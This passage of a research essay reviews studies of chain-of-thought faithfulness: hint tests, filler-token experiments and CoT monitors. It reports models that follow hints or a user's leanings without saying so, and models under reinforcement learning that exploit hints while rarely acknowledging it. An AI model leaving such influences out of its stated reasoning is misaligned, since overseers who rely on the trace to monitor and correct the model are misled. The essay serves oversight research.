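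Accuracy figures support this reply. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li, Yang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 27.0% without a chain of thought and 68.6% with one. On ProsQA, a planning benchmark, accuracy rose from near zero to over 94%. The logit lens suggested that models often reached their ProsQA answers well before the text stated them, but given the near-zero accuracy, they probably could not have reached them without writing anything. Some of the gain may come from extra computation. But when Jia and Mu inserted errors into traces, the answer often changed on harder benchmarks, so the content of the text matters there.

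Wang accepts much of this for tasks that force a model to write down intermediate results or pass them to another program. The remaining disagreement is largely about how common such tasks are. Text can also be essential to a calculation and still describe it badly. For example, the digits "408" can carry a result to the next step, whatever method produced them. "Wait, let me check" carries no result, but it may make the network more likely to look for an error. That would fit the gpt-oss traces in which such steps came before changes in the probe's confidence.

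Labelling a passage as verification is a narrower claim than either side of this dispute makes, and researchers could test it directly. They could trace the circuits in a few hundred passages with that label and count how often the second result depends on the new working.

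## What reasoning does the text leave out?

Circuit tracing could test the checks that a model writes down, but a taxonomy can't capture the checks it makes silently, because they leave no passage to label. If a judge finds no verification in 200 traces, the model probably writes checks in less than about 1.5% of its traces, but it might still check silently in all of them.

If every written check is a real one, the rate in the text is the product of two other rates:

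$$P(\text{written}) = P(\text{performed}) \times P(\text{written} \mid \text{performed})$$

Suppose two models each check their result on 60% of problems, but one writes down 90% of its checks and the other 30%. Checking would appear in 54% of the first model's chains of thought and 18% of the second's, although both models check equally often. A rate of zero could mean that a model never checks or never writes its checks down.

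To tell these apart, researchers need cases where they know what the network did, whether or not it appears in the text. Hint tests provide such cases for one operation, the use of a clue in the prompt.

### How a hint test works

The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. They compared similar prompts that differed in some biasing feature, a design described in the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Some features changed the model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought, such as a pattern in the position of the correct option across the example questions.

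Anthropic researchers developed a version for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the same basic procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to A.
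4. Have a judge read the new trace and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. The Anthropic study used six hints, including someone's opinion, an earlier turn in which the model had supposedly chosen the hinted option, a black square beside the correct option in every example, and a snippet of grading code containing the answer.

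According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Someone labelling those traces for "uses a hint" would have found almost no examples.

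However, a changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, those 16 changes would have looked like cases where the model used a hint without mentioning it. The Anthropic study corrected for chance, but it assumed that chance switches are spread evenly over the options, when they actually favour the correct one.

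Hint tests also skip the cases where the hint doesn't change the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, these made up 67–76% of cases, and many models didn't mention the hint in those traces either. The omission may be harmless if the model ignored the hint, but the model may also have considered the hint and rejected it without writing that down.

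### How much the rate depends on the judge

Young tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size predicted little, while the type of hint and the method of judging the traces mattered more. Young compared a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a procedure that searched for keywords, then sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
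| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate in the keyword-search column and the second-lowest in the Claude Sonnet 4 column. The keyword search counts any trace with a phrase like "the professor said", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Models evidently often mention the professor and then write as if they had reached the answer independently.

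DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the original. Young used more explicit hints, which may account for part of the gap. But *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication run mostly by an automated research system at Redwood Research, used the original wording and also found R1 far more faithful than first reported. Its judge was Claude Opus 4.8. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces, the rate was close to the original. R1 may have acknowledged hints more often than the original study reported, although nobody has correct labels that would show which judge is right.

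All 30 models in the replication acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, which fell to 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. The remaining gap is probably because a model can usually find a sound argument for a correct answer, so its trace makes sense without mentioning the hint. If so, an unwritten influence is hardest to notice when the written reasoning is good. The newest GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged hints they had followed, but the judge could read only summaries of their reasoning.

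Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested cues closer to everyday use than a line about a Stanford professor. They asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's leanings in the context. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

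Gema and colleagues counted how often a model that sided with the user wrote down its decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this less often when information about the user came from a tool instead of the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the user's preference instead of being told it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence, since each question had only two sides, and in those cases the model had no decision to record. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the information about the user.

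### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count every omission as a false account. A network computes a great deal in parallel, so any short verbal description must leave most of it out.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this with three small models by sampling many traces per question and calculating the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this chance approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces and stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, it hardly rose with more traces. They conclude that the professor hint often goes unmentioned because the trace is incomplete, while leaving out the other two hints is real unfaithfulness.

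The 90% is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. Sampling 16 traces also doesn't give any single trace more space to mention it. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but a reader who sees only one trace usually won't learn about the hint.

Their other argument is better. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect went through the written reasoning even when the text never mentioned the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write only arguments for A, which might then lead it to answer A. A judge could label each argument correctly, and each could affect the answer,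 but the trace would still omit why the model argued for A.

### Answers with no working at all

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, studied cases where the text leaves out a whole calculation rather than just a hint. They gave 13 models problems such as multiplying two four-digit numbers and had them answer immediately. In a second condition, they put irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them.

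| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, the most of any model. But researchers can't insert the filler themselves through its API, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have inflated the result.

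The paper concentrates on the gains from filler, but its results without filler show at least as much about what a taxonomy misses. Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8% of the multiplications right without writing any intermediate steps. There are about 40 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have broken the problem down somehow, yet a judge would find no decomposition or computation in any of its responses.

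How the filler helps is less clear. In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, the benefit persisted when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question, so in that case it can't have come from extra calculation on the problem at those tokens, which would be the natural explanation. The best type of filler differed between models and tasks, and some types lowered accuracy. The gains were small compared with those from an ordinary chain of thought, and all the tasks were artificial.

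### When a model has to write

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reasoning may appear in the text. A model may need to write it, because a long enough series of dependent steps doesn't fit into the network's layers. Or it may tend to write it because of its training. The second reason is much less dependable, and it is the only one that applies to the usual hints, because a model can use "the answer is (A)" without any working.

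METR therefore varied how hard the clue was to use. It wrote 131 clues. Some gave the answer outright, and others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model almost never solved it when made to answer at once. The questions were maths problems with whole-number answers, and the model had failed each one ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

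Among 21,272 traces with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues for the same general conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Jia and Mu's results also fit this conclusion, since errors inserted into a trace changed the answer more often on harder benchmarks.

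But the three exceptions depend on a generous definition, under which the model only had to show its steps, even if it gave a false reason for taking them. In METR's invented example for the clue "7 + 8 * 2", the model multiplies 8 by 2 because of a dream and later adds 7. A judge would correctly label both steps as computation, but the trace still wouldn't show where the numbers came from. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, even the complex clues didn't produce reliably faithful traces. METR also had to instruct the models forcefully to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them, and this may have made them write about the clues more than usual.

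*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning becomes more common as problems get harder, which seems to contradict METR. But METR's result is about how hard the clue is to use, and a model can still leave an easy clue unmentioned on a very hard question. Problems can also be hard for different reasons. A long calculation has many steps, and a model that can't hold them all internally has to write them down. An obscure factual question may be hard because the model doesn't know the answer, and writing more won't supply it. *FaithCoT-Bench* does find more faithful reasoning in logic and maths than on factual questions.

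This makes a zero rate more informative for some behaviours than for others. If a model solves a problem that it can't solve without writing, and the judge finds no decomposition in its trace, then probably either the judge missed it or the definition excluded it. But a model can compare two numbers without writing anything, so the absence of a comparison from the text is very weak evidence that the model didn't make one.

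### Predicting behaviour from an incomplete trace

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticises the common assumption that a chain of thought explains the model's answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to make models interpretable. Researchers who work on monitorability require less of a chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues ask how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from it.

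A trace can show that a model used a clue even if it leaves out the clue's role in the answer. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each maths problem and trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the traces that used one, and did about as well when the clues were so easy that the model often didn't acknowledge them. If a model fails to solve a hard problem in its trace but then confidently gives an answer it hasn't derived, it has probably used a clue, whether or not it mentions one. A behaviour's absence from the trace can therefore help detect clue use, even though it is poor evidence that the network didn't perform the operation.

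The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the traces without a clue. If 100 traces in 10,000 used a clue, it would flag about 99 of them along with 376 others, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. METR took the two kinds of trace from different problems. The ones without a clue came from problems the model could sometimes solve, so the detector may have done well partly by recognising problems that were too hard for the model.

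*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains everything needed to reach the same output (coverage). Several frontier models received high ratings for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. But a trace can have full coverage and still describe a process the model didn't use. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. A person could follow that explanation to reach 95, but the circuits that Anthropic traced had no carrying step.

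Omissions can also make prediction worse. Gema and colleagues had two language models detect when an answer had followed the user's preference, and both did worse in the conditions where the traces left out more of these decisions. The share of reasoning that models write down may also change from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that monitorability declined from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If a behaviour becomes rarer in a newer model's traces, researchers would need a test with a known operation, such as a hint test, to find out whether the model does it less or just writes about it less.
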